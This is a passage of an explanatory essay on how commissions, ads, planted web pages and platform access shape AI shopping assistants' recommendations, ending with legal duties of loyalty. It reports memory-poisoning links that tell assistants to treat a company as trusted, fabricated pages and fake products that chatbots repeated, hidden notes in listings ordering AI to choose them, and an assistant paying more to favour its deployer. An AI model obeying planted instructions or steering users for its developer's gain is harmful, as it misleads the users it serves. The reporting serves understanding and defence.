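With equal commissions, only 75 percent of users would get the more suitable product, because the assistant's information is imperfect. When 40 percent of users discover a wrong recommendation, the commission makes almost no difference. When only 4 percent do, the assistant always recommends A, and users do no better than by choosing at random.

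A large company also has to worry that journalists or researchers will catch it steering users, because it could then lose many customers who had never noticed a bad recommendation themselves. A small, little-known developer has less to lose.

Disclosing an assistant's objective might help when users can't judge the results. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes work by Erlei in which human experts who cared about their customers could outcompete selfish ones by delegating to a language model with a transparent objective. Without that transparency, customers trusted the model less than a human expert. OpenAI's promise of independent answers is less informative than a transparent objective because users have to trust the company to keep it.

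### Evidence that ChatGPT sells poorly

In *ChatGPT Can't Sell*, Tannenbaum (2026) argues that ChatGPT acts as a buyer's adviser and makes a poor salesperson. Tannenbaum searched the first replies to 279 apparent purchase requests and found recommending phrases, such as "best option", in 22.6 percent of the replies, but no phrases that moved towards a sale, such as "add to cart" or "book a demo". In a newer sample from GPT-5.4, phrases that moved towards a sale appeared in none of the answers to requests that only asked for a recommendation, and in about 9.5 percent of answers to requests that mentioned buying or booking. Tannenbaum thinks this restraint is probably good for users.

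A pilot with a smaller model, GPT-5-nano, compared an ordinary assistant with one told to act as a sales representative. The sales version proposed a next step in all five cases and the ordinary one in two, but each version clearly chose the right product in only three. In one case, the sales version recommended a two-year contract to a customer who needed an office and expected it might be too small after six months.

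This is some evidence that ChatGPT doesn't push people to buy. It is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT doesn't steer them, because an assistant can favour a brand without urging anyone to buy it. The persuasive e-book chatbot, for example, steered people partly by attaching caveats to the other books. The 279 requests also come from a collection that ends in July 2025, more than six months before ChatGPT had ads. And Tannenbaum's company has commercial ties to Javo, an AI sales agent, so it has a reason to emphasise how badly ChatGPT sells.

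### Testing whether payment changes the answer

An incentive to steer isn't proof of steering. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

> P(*x* | do(*π*), *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | do(∅), *u*, *c*)

The first is the probability that the assistant recommends product *x* to a user with preferences *u* in context *c* under the commercial arrangement *π*. The second is the same probability without the arrangement. Comparing the two is the test proposed earlier for the hotel commission.

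OpenAI could run this test on its own systems. An outsider could try a rough version by sending the same shopping questions from Free accounts and from Plus accounts, which have no ads. Any difference in the answers, however, might come from the plans' different models or settings. The comparison would also miss any influence that training had built into the answers on both plans.

Shopify's programme is harder to test from outside. As Search Engine Journal points out, developers who haven't joined receive only ordinary results, and Shopify doesn't name any developer who has joined.

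## Planted and false information in what assistants read

A seller can influence an assistant without paying the company behind it, because many assistants search the web before they answer and anyone can publish a web page. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested whether false information on a web page would affect an assistant's answers. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, he published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and he put himself first, citing a contest that did not exist.

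Within a day, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews in its search results were repeating the claim almost word for word. ChatGPT also repeated it, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Nobody had paid for the answers, so *w* was zero and the error came from the evidence.

When Gizmodo later asked the same kind of question, Google no longer named Germain, and ChatGPT, when pressed, traced the story to one misleading or humorous source. The BBC had already reported the hoax by then, so these corrections are weak evidence of how assistants handle false claims that nobody has exposed.

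The topic suited a hoax because nobody else had written about it. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* calls a question a "data void" when it has so few reliable sources that an assistant has little to check a claim against. Southern's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (2026) describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no effect.

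In March 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed chatbots recommending the Apollo-9, a smartwatch that CCTV had made up. China Media Project (2026) reports that one chatbot recommended the watch within hours of fake reviews and expert endorsements appearing, and that several platforms did so three days later. There was plenty of information about real watches, which should make a fake one harder to pass off, but nobody had published anything critical of the Apollo-9. The assistants also missed an obvious warning sign, since the advertised features included "quantum-entanglement sensors", according to The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026).

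Both demonstrations show that this can happen, but not how often it does. Germain also found cases that were not staged. For example, AI answers repeated a cannabis company's false claim that its gummies had no side effects, and answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey drew on the clinics' own press releases.

### Recommendations planted in memory

Some assistants keep notes about a user from one conversation to the next. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add themselves to these notes. Clicking a button on their websites for an AI summary of the page also sent the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If this works, the assistant treats the company's request as the user's own preference.

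Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different instructions of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive instructions contained a complete sales pitch.

These figures count attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked the links or how many recommendations changed as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. Its examples of serious harm, such as a business that invests its reserves in cryptocurrency and collapses, are hypothetical. Microsoft also sells software that can search for these links, which gives it some reason to stress the danger.

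A planted memory affects only one user, while a false web page can mislead anyone who asks about its subject. But the memory can influence that user's conversations for months, even after they have forgotten the click that planted it.

### Writing pages for assistants

Generative engine optimisation is the trade of writing web pages so that AI systems will use them and recommend the products they describe. It grew out of the business of getting pages to the top of search results. Mint's *How businesses are manipulating ChatGPT results* says that a growing number of small and medium-sized businesses pay large sums for it. One practitioner, Evan Bailyn, says that AI now accounts for an average of 44 percent of his clients' visits from other sites and apps, though he has an interest in saying so. Industry reports value the Chinese market at more than 4 billion yuan (about $600 million), according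 to City News Service's *In an Age of AI Shopping Assistants, Conventional Wisdom Prevails*.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, credits Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) with naming generative engine optimization and developing its first experimental protocol. Researchers in this field usually measure visibility, meaning how much of a page appears in the answer and how prominently. This measures whether the publisher gained, but not whether the user got a better answer.

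The review finds strong evidence that a page can change an AI system's answer once the system has retrieved it. But an experiment that gives the page directly to the model doesn't test whether the system would retrieve it, and so may overstate what a seller can achieve on the open web.

*E-GEO* (2025) tested whether rewriting product listings could raise their rank in AI shopping results, using 13,746 detailed product requests matched to Amazon listings. It treated a product's position in the AI's ranked list as a stand-in for clicks and revenue, and found a rewriting strategy that worked across different products and five AI systems. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) found that preferences vary a lot between subjects and that each model has its own. The two findings could both be right, because *E-GEO* covers only shopping. If one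 rewrite does work on several assistants, switching assistants or checking with a second one gives users little protection.

Optimisation can also help the user. A hotel that adds accurate noise measurements to its page makes it easier for an assistant to find a quiet room, and the rewritten product titles in the mock shop were meant to be true. The review points out that helpful rewrites and hidden instructions both reach the system as changes to the text it reads. A filter that blocks hidden instructions may therefore also block some helpful rewrites.

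### A bottle with 447,221 reviews

An assistant can also read a wrong number that nobody is known to have planted. In October 2026, Search Engine Journal's *3 AI Models Shopped Shopify’s Catalog* gave three Claude models the same 20 products from Shopify's catalogue and the request "water bottle", and had each model choose 50 times. One bottle, sold by the brand nobl for $29, was listed with 5.0 stars from 447,221 reviews. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked it 45 times and Claude Sonnet 5 picked it 39 times. Haiku quoted the number of reviews every time.

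The shop's page showed 6,537 reviews. The catalogue's record for one colour of the bottle showed 1,674, with an average of 4.2 stars. The larger number rose by six later the same day, so it may be a live count, but the tester could not work out what it counted.

This was informational capture only if somebody inflated the number to sell bottles, and the models had no way to tell whether anyone had. They also had no web access, so they couldn't compare the number with the shop's page.

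In the mock shop, doubling a product's number of reviews raised the chance that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose it from 10 to 12.9 percent. The catalogue's figure is about 68 times the shop's, or about six doublings. If each doubling had the same effect on the odds, the chance would rise from 10 to about 39 percent. This is only a rough estimate of how much such an error could matter, because the models and products were different. Search Engine Journal also did not repeat its test with the smaller number, so some of the 84 choices might have gone to this bottle anyway.

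The third model, Claude Opus 5, instead picked a bottle with 4.6 stars from 34,394 reviews all 50 times and called it the "safest default". A more careful model would not remove the problem entirely. Search Engine Journal had earlier found that Shopify's catalogue ranks products with more reviews higher, so an inflated count could also affect which products reach the model.

### When silence gives a seller away

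Buyers have always relied on sellers for much of their information. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied the conditions under which buyers can learn everything they need from sellers. In the simplest case, a seller can prove how good a product is or say nothing, but cannot lie, and the buyer knows that the seller has the proof.

Suppose hotels come in five equally common levels of quietness, from 1 (the noisiest) to 5. Each can publish a certified noise measurement for free, and each wants the assistant to estimate its level as high as possible. If no hotel published, the assistant would estimate 3 for all of them. Hotels at levels 4 and 5 would do better by publishing, which would lower the average level of the hotels that don't publish.

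| Hotels still silent | Best estimate for a silent hotel | Hotels that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 5 | 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
| Levels 1 to 3 | 2 | Level 3 |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 1.5 | Level 2 |
| Level 1 | 1 | None |

Only the noisiest hotels have nothing to gain by publishing. A sceptical assistant can follow this reasoning to the end and treat any silent hotel as a 1, and every hotel above that level then has a reason to publish. The assistant learns the truth about all of them, although none of them wanted to help it. (The airline in the earlier example of Bayesian persuasion did better because it could commit in advance to a display that mixed good flights with bad ones.)

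### What lets sellers hide

The argument fails if sellers can't prove their claims. If hotels can claim level 5 without proof, they all will, and the claim is worthless. A sceptical assistant goes back to estimating 3 for all of them, and the quietest hotel has no way to stand out. A gullible assistant estimates 5 for all of them and overrates the noisiest by 4. Publishing the claims about the Apollo-9 likewise required no proof.

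It also fails if the assistant never considers the missing fact, such as noise at a hotel, and so doesn't notice the omission. If it assumes that hotels that omit the fact are average, only those at levels 4 and 5 publish it. The assistant then rates all the others at 3, although their true average is 2.

Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* reports an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma in which eight models chose between coffees and had to request each fact separately. With a vaguely worded goal, they chose the coffee with the lowest price by weight in 89 percent of sessions when requests were free, but in only 29 percent when each request had a simulated cost of $10. They often didn't check the weight of the package. When the instructions clearly asked for the lowest price by weight, the figure with costly requests was 83 percent. No real assistant pays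 $10 to read a label, but opening pages does take time and computing power, and a seller can put an unflattering fact where few assistants will look. (The working paper has not been through peer review.)

Sources that look independent may also share one origin. Suppose a product has an even chance of being good, and an honest reviewer praises 80 percent of good products and 40 percent of bad ones. Each favourable review then doubles the odds that the product is good. Five independent ones raise the odds to 32 to 1, a probability of 97 percent. If four of the reviews are copies of the fifth, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If the seller wrote all five and would have written them for a bad product too, the probability is still 50 percent. An assistant that can't tell these cases apart will put the probability at 97 percent in all three.

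Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition can make up for a lack of scepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the hotel example, suppose a rival can publish the same noise measurement. The hotel publishes at levels 4 and 5, and the rival publishes at levels 1 and 2. Neither publishes at level 3, which the naive assistant assumes by default. But this requires a rival with proof and a reason to use it. No one had written a rebuttal to the claim about the fictional hot dog champion, because no one stood to lose business from it.

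### Weighting sources

An assistant can give less weight to sources with a stake in the answer or a poor record. OpenAI told the Mint column's writer that it tries to detect low-credibility sources, and Google said that its AI search features rely on its established ranking systems. A December 2025 study by the marketing firm Ahrefs, cited by BGR, suggests that ChatGPT still used many low-credibility sources. When the researcher asked it for recommendations, it relied on blogs and online lists about 67 percent of the time, and the researcher considered a third of these sites to have little authority.

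Google seems to have become stricter since then. It extended its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers (Southern, 2026, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*). Some companies publish lists that rank their own product first. Google's AI Overviews cited such lists 38 percent less often than before, and 83 percent of the AI answers that did cite one left out the company that published it (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). A system can therefore use other information from a page without adopting the company's ranking of itself.

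This works when the author is obvious. But if assistants discount a company's own list, the company has a reason to get the same claim onto a site that looks independent, where it is harder to discount. Even a reliable site may host comments from strangers, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts the site may trust the comments too. Strict weighting also hurts honest newcomers, since a good hotel that opened last month has few sources about it besides its own website.

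### Cross-checking

Comparing the catalogue with the shop's page would have quickly exposed the odd review count. Cross-checking works well when two sources are unlikely to share the same error, but as the review example showed, it is useless when the sources are copies of the same material.

The assistant also has to act on what it finds. In November 2026, Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* described a test in which nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shopped for Christmas presents among ten made-up listings. One listing was an obviously fake deal, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price no more than a quarter of the usual one. The models bought it on 37 percent of the trips when it was available. Claude Opus never bought it, while Claude Haiku bought it 60 percent of the time.

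In 137 of the 315 cases where the models wrote that a deal looked suspicious, they bought the fake anyway. Before one purchase, Claude Sonnet reasoned that the low price might be a trap but that "nothing in the data points to that". The low price was itself evidence in the data, and the model gave it too little weight.

The models bought the fake on 19 percent of trips when the user stated no preference and on 53 percent when the user asked for the best value. In earlier experiments, stating a preference usually protected the user from a default or a sponsor. Here the false numbers made the fake look like the best value, so a model that followed the request was more likely to choose it.

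Another listing on each shelf contained a hidden note telling AI systems to choose it, and this worked only 14 times in 6,156 trips. These models were much better at ignoring a stranger's order than at doubting a stranger's facts. (Since the tester put a fake on the shelf deliberately, 37 percent is not an estimate of how often real shoppers buy one.)

A company may also have an assistant that can spot false claims but not use it to do so. Digital Trends' *Amazon and Walmart’s AI can spot fake ‘Made in USA’ labels* describes a Columbia Law School study in which both retailers' assistants could identify listings that contradicted themselves about where a product was made. According to the study, the retailers don't use this ability to flag or remove the listings.

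### Provenance and asking the user

Provenance is a record of who made a claim and how it reached the assistant. It could show that five reviews came from one account, or that a reviewer had bought the product. A review tied to a confirmed purchase is closer to proof than an anonymous one, so provenance would restore some of the conditions for the disclosure result. But it doesn't show that a claim is true. Knowing that the figure of 447,221 came from Shopify's own catalogue did not make it more accurate.

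Knowing where information came from seems more useful against planted memories, because what matters about a stored preference is whether the user expressed it. Microsoft says its protections include separating users' instructions from outside content. It also lets people view and delete what Copilot has stored, but this helps only those who think to look.

An assistant could also ask the user. This helps little when the user has read the same false reviews, as the off-switch example showed, but users know whether they ever chose to favour a company, so a question such as "Did you ask me to prefer this supplier?" could expose a planted memory. In the Christmas test, a user could probably have seen that a $6 candle was suspicious next to others at $24 to $40. The models had a tool for asking questions but used it only 10 times across the 315 cases of doubt, always to ask for a slipper size.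 A question about the Apollo-9 watch would have been less useful, because a shopper who has never heard of it can't tell from its name that it doesn't exist.

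## Amazon's own assistant and the outside agents it blocks

False reviews mislead an assistant about products it can see, but a shop can also decide which assistants see its products at all. That decision determines the menu, *M*, in the choice rule. Amazon blocks several outside assistants from its store, and it offers its own assistants, one of which buys from other companies' websites.

### What Amazon's own tools reach

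In May 2026 Amazon introduced Alexa for Shopping, an assistant inside its own store. Its Buy for Me tool, which dates from 2025, lets customers buy from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon's app. AI Central's *The Checkout Wars* reports that Buy for Me covered 65,000 products at launch and more than 500,000 by November 2025. Amazon says it takes no commission on these sales. The seller ships the goods and handles returns.

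Amazon copied product information from these companies' sites without asking first and left them to opt out if they objected. Angie Chua, who runs Bobo Design Studio, learned that she was part of the programme only when orders came in from unfamiliar Amazon email addresses. Amazon was offering products she had deleted, and some listings had AI-generated images of items she had never sold. After she complained on Instagram in January 2026, more than 180 small businesses contacted her with similar stories. Buy for Me gives shoppers more products to choose from, but at least some of the information about those products was wrong.

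Amazon also has a financial incentive for its assistants to favour products in its own store over similar ones elsewhere. It earns money from sales and advertisements in its store but, by its own account, no commission on purchases made through Buy for Me. This incentive is not evidence that Amazon's assistants do favour the store's products.

Advertisers can already pay for sponsored prompts, which are suggested questions about their products that the assistant answers if the shopper clicks on them. The answer can be accurate and still help the advertiser because the question influences what the shopper thinks about, as in Li's headphone example.

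Amazon has reported 48 percent more purchases and 21 percent more spending among shoppers who click the prompts. Some or all of this difference may reflect who chooses to click, since people who are about to buy something probably ask more questions about it. Suppose shoppers who have nearly decided buy half the time, and shoppers who are only browsing buy 10 percent of the time. If 67.5 percent of those who click have nearly decided, compared with 37.5 percent of the rest, then those who click buy 37 percent of the time and the rest buy 25 percent of the time. Those who click would therefore buy 48 percent more often even if the prompts had no effect.

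To measure the effect, Amazon would have to show the prompts to a random half of its shoppers and compare everyone in that half with everyone in the other. Even then, higher sales wouldn't show that shoppers had bought better products, because the persuasive chatbot in the e-book experiment also sold more of what it promoted.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose built-in assistant can log into a user's Amazon account and place orders. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was deliberately evading its attempts to identify the assistant. It objected that Perplexity's terms let the company collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. It also said Comet gave customers worse service, for example by not offering to add a product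 to a delivery already on its way.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November, mainly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. It also made a parallel claim under a California law. Perplexity argued that an assistant acting on a user's instructions has the same right to be on the site as the user. It called the lawsuit an attempt to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with", according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

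Amazon disputes that advertising is its motive (FindLaw, 2026). Perplexity's suspicion is still reasonable, because an agent that goes straight to an item may not load most of the advertisements. Amazon could have real security concerns and also stand to lose advertising revenue.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in Courthouse News' *Perplexity AI asks Ninth Circuit to allow shopping tool on Amazon*. The law firm Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces this reasoning to an earlier case, *Power Ventures*, under which a website can revoke an outside company's access even if the user consents.

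The order never took effect. Perplexity asked the court to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover any harm from the order. Chesney refused because she had too little information to estimate the losses, which concerned only Comet's access to password-protected accounts (PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*). Perplexity appealed the next day, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order on the day it was due to begin (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Perplexity, together with the browser maker Mozilla and others.

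### Who enters the shop

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on how the anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The case depended on whether the user or Perplexity accesses Amazon. When a user asks Comet's assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026)). The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon, through the user's own computer. They wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic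 AI Accessing Amazon* (2026)). They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals.

The ruling's benefit to users is limited. The judges confined it to the meaning of "access" in the anti-hacking laws and to the facts of the case, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the result depends on how the software is built, so a court might rule differently on an agent that visits the shop from its developer's servers.

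If the assistant is treated as a tool and the user as the one accessing Amazon's site, the user may also be responsible for what the assistant does there. In a comment on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, since Amazon might now bring claims against them instead.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the appeal, and on September 10 the court left the ruling in place. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the original opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that in the complaint Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals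 court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

Perplexity asked the trial court to dismiss the new version. At a hearing on November 20, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's own employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By December 1 the judge had dismissed some claims but allowed those about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has issued a final ruling on whether Amazon can block a user's agent, and for now Comet may shop on Amazon.

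### Blocking Muse

A shop can block an agent without a court order if it can recognise the agent. On September 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can shop, send emails and fill out forms. Amazon asked Meta to take Amazon.com out of Muse, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of September 20. Bishop (2026) first reported the dispute in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Users who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated conditions of use that customers had agreed to.

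Amazon's objections resembled those it had made to Comet. Amazon said Meta never told it that Muse would visit the store, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that Muse seemed to capture and store customers' login details. Amazon's terms require an agent to add a short piece of identifying text to each request it sends, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods because it uses them from secure storage. Muse pays with a single-use card number (Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*) and asks the user to confirm sensitive actions.

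An Amazon spokesperson said apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. She compared Muse to food delivery apps and online travel agencies. According to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall*, Amazon says its own external shopping feature meets this standard because it identifies itself and lets brands opt out. The two cases differ because Meta refused when Amazon asked it to leave Amazon's store out. But a small business can't opt out of a programme it has never heard of, and Chua learned about Amazon's from her orders.

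### Security, accountability and comparison

A shop has good reasons to want to know whether a person or an agent is buying. Without knowing that, it can't be sure the customer approved the purchase. Companies also haven't settled who bears the loss when an order is fraudulent or the customer says the agent misunderstood. Best Buy's terms make customers responsible for what their agents do, while American Express now covers some charges caused by an agent's error, as NDTV Profit reports.

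But a shop can also block agents that identify themselves, so Amazon's identification rule gives outside developers a reason to hide their agents. Hiding them then confirms the shop's suspicions. Identification would be easier to accept if a shop couldn't refuse an agent simply because it competes with the shop's own.

An assistant can usually compare prices and reviews without logging in to anyone's account. The risks to passwords and payments arise when it signs in and buys. Gap and Coach already let agents browse their catalogues but not complete a purchase, so an assistant can still suggest their products and the user only has to check out. Amazon's block on Muse covers its whole store, which seems to be more than payment security requires.

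Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages, so customers see products chosen without regard to their shopping history. That may be a loss for someone who always buys the same coffee, but it is part of the appeal for someone who wants an independent comparison.

Walmart and Sephora admit selected agents, while eBay, Kohl's and United Airlines restrict or block some of what agents do. The options a user sees therefore depend on which assistant they picked, and they may not know which sites it couldn't access.

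### A loyal outsider and a biased insider

Suppose the best kettle on Amazon is worth $30 more to a user than its price. Another kettle there is worth $24 more than its price, and its seller pays Amazon $8 in advertising when it sells. The table compares how much the user loses with different assistants, depending on how good the best kettle in other shops is. It assumes that Amazon's assistant gives a dollar of advertising revenue as much weight as a dollar of value to the user, though nobody has shown that it does.

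| Who chooses | Best kettle elsewhere is worth $20 | Best kettle elsewhere is worth $27 |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal outside assistant, blocked from Amazon | $10 | $3 |
| Amazon's assistant, counting the advertising payment | $6 | $6 |
| User, after seeing both suggestions | $6 | $3 |
| Loyal outside assistant, admitted to Amazon | $0 | $0 |

The loyal assistant does worse than the biased one when the other shops have little to offer. Asking both helps if the user can judge the two suggested kettles. But neither assistant will suggest the best kettle, and the user has to do some of the comparing they wanted to delegate.

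The developer of an outside assistant may also have interests of its own, even if it earns nothing from the sale. In November 2026 two users sued Perplexity, alleging that Comet kept recording the websites they visited after they had turned tracking off (CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*). Perplexity had not responded when the report appeared. If the allegation is true, an agent could shop faithfully for a user while its developer collected browsing data the user had tried to withhold.

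### The price of admission

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has indicated that the company could work with outside agents it now blocks if the two sides agree on commercial terms. Walmart already partners with Meta to help shoppers find Black Friday deals through Muse.

Such deals could give users more options, but their terms could also change how the assistant chooses among those options. The table lists some possible terms for an outside assistant comparing a $100 coffee maker on Amazon with one from another shop. The middle column shows how much each term adds to the score of Amazon's product if the assistant gives full weight to its developer's income.

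| Term of access | Change in the score of Amazon's product | Likely effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays Amazon $1 million a year | $0 | None on a single purchase |
| Developer pays Amazon 2% of each sale | −$2 | Towards other shops |
| Amazon pays the developer 3% of each sale | +$3 | Towards Amazon |
| Assistant must read Amazon's sponsored products first | $0 | Towards products with a sponsor |
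| Assistant may not compare Amazon's prices with other shops' | $0 | Better offers elsewhere drop out |

Like Shopify's commissions, the payments per sale create a conflict of interest that the assistant didn't have while Amazon blocked it. The last two terms would affect the assistant's recommendations even if payments didn't, because they change the information it has and the products it can offer. A user who knew only that the developer received no commission wouldn't know about either term.

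The yearly fee is the least likely to distort a single choice, because the developer owes the same amount whatever its assistant recommends. But $1 million comes to 10 cents per purchase for a company whose assistant makes 10 million purchases a year, and $10 for one whose assistant makes 100,000. Meta could easily afford the fee, but a small developer that charges users a subscription and has no other business to protect might not be able to, even though its assistant could have fewer conflicts of interest than Meta's.

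## A legal duty of loyalty for AI agents

A person buying on someone else's behalf would break the law of agency by secretly taking money from Amazon to favour its coffee makers. An AI assistant that did the same probably wouldn't, because the law doesn't treat software as an agent. Several scholars and an American senator want the companies behind AI assistants to owe duties to their users.

### What a human agent owes

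In American law, an agency relationship begins when a principal asks an agent to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The agent then owes the principal loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure.

Loyalty means acting for the principal's benefit. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000. The agent may not charge the principal $10,000 and keep the difference, even though the principal expected to pay that much. An agent can also breach the duty of loyalty without harming the principal. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford policy brief, gives the example of a lawyer who trades shares using a client's information.

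Care means acting with the diligence a competent person would show in the same position. Obedience means following instructions and staying within the authority the principal has given, which covers whatever the agent reasonably thinks the task requires. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who allows up to $100 to send a document overnight. The agent may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the courier seems more reliable, but an agent who spends $150 has to pay the extra $50. Disclosure means telling the principal about conflicts of interest and other facts that matter to the job.

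### Why the duty would fall on a company

Software can't take on these duties. It can't consent to act for anyone, and it has no money to compensate a user it has harmed. The law treats it as an instrument of the person using it, and the Ninth Circuit saw Perplexity's assistant the same way.

The companies behind the software don't automatically owe these duties either. Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to impose them under existing law, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent directly, and a user who gives ChatGPT a task doesn't control OpenAI.

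A company could accept the duties by contract. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the companies had accepted them. The terms warned users about errors, limited the companies' liability and left users responsible for relying on the answers.

Greenwood considers this a commercial choice, because software companies that serve law firms often agree to act as the firm's agent in a limited role. Law firms have a strong reason to insist on such terms. A lawyer can lose legal privilege over a client's secrets by sharing them with an outsider, but not necessarily by sharing them with an agent who is helping the lawyer. Shoppers have less bargaining power, and few will read the contract before asking an AI agent to buy something.

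### From a design goal to a legal duty

In 2020 Anthony Aguirre and colleagues proposed "AI loyalty" as a design goal. They wanted AI systems to minimise conflicts of interest, make any remaining conflicts visible, and put users' interests first.

Riedl and Desai extended the idea to assistants that buy things. Computer scientists usually model an agent and the person who sets its objective, but a commercial assistant also has a deployer, the company that offers it to users. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and the assistant finds it for $425 from one seller and $450 from another. It pays $450 because its deployer has a deal with the second seller. The user gets the item within budget and may never learn about the lower price. By the usual standards for AI models, the assistant was helpful and did no apparent harm, but a human agent who did this would have been disloyal. Riedl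 and Desai want developers to train models to be loyal to the user, except where that would mean breaking the law.

That depends on the developer and the deployer wanting a loyal assistant. Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling an agent, such as incentive pay, monitoring and enforcement, will work well on AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret and that operate at great speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to assign liability.

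Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on both the company that trains the model and the company that deploys it. Both would have to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, and neither could let it steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine users' interests. They could use the data they collected only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. They would also need the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

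The brief would apply these rules only when an assistant acts with authority that the user has delegated, starting with sectors such as health care and finance. A hotel booking would probably fall outside the rules at first.

### Senator Warner's bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, or AI AGENT Act, would cover shopping from the start. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released it as a discussion draft on June 29, 2026.

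Under the draft, a platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to let them appoint an outside assistant to shop and manage their accounts. The assistant's provider would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. Amazon could still refuse an assistant that failed reasonable security standards, but it would have to report the refusal, and the provider could appeal. Any fee for access would have to be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing it. A charge of 2 percent of every sale might be hard to justify.

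The assistant, which the draft calls a "custodial user agent", could not make purchases in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", causes foreseeable harm, or conflicts with the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care, skill and diligence of "an ordinarily prudent person" and keep records that the user could inspect. It could use the user's data only to provide the service, and never for advertising. Users could not waive any of these duties, so a provider could not avoid them by changing its terms of service.

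The wording about benefit is flawed because the draft defines the assistant as software, separately from the company that provides it, while a commission benefits the company. The FTC would probably read the clause to include the company, since software has no use for a benefit. A clearer text would name the provider and anyone else who pays or is paid.

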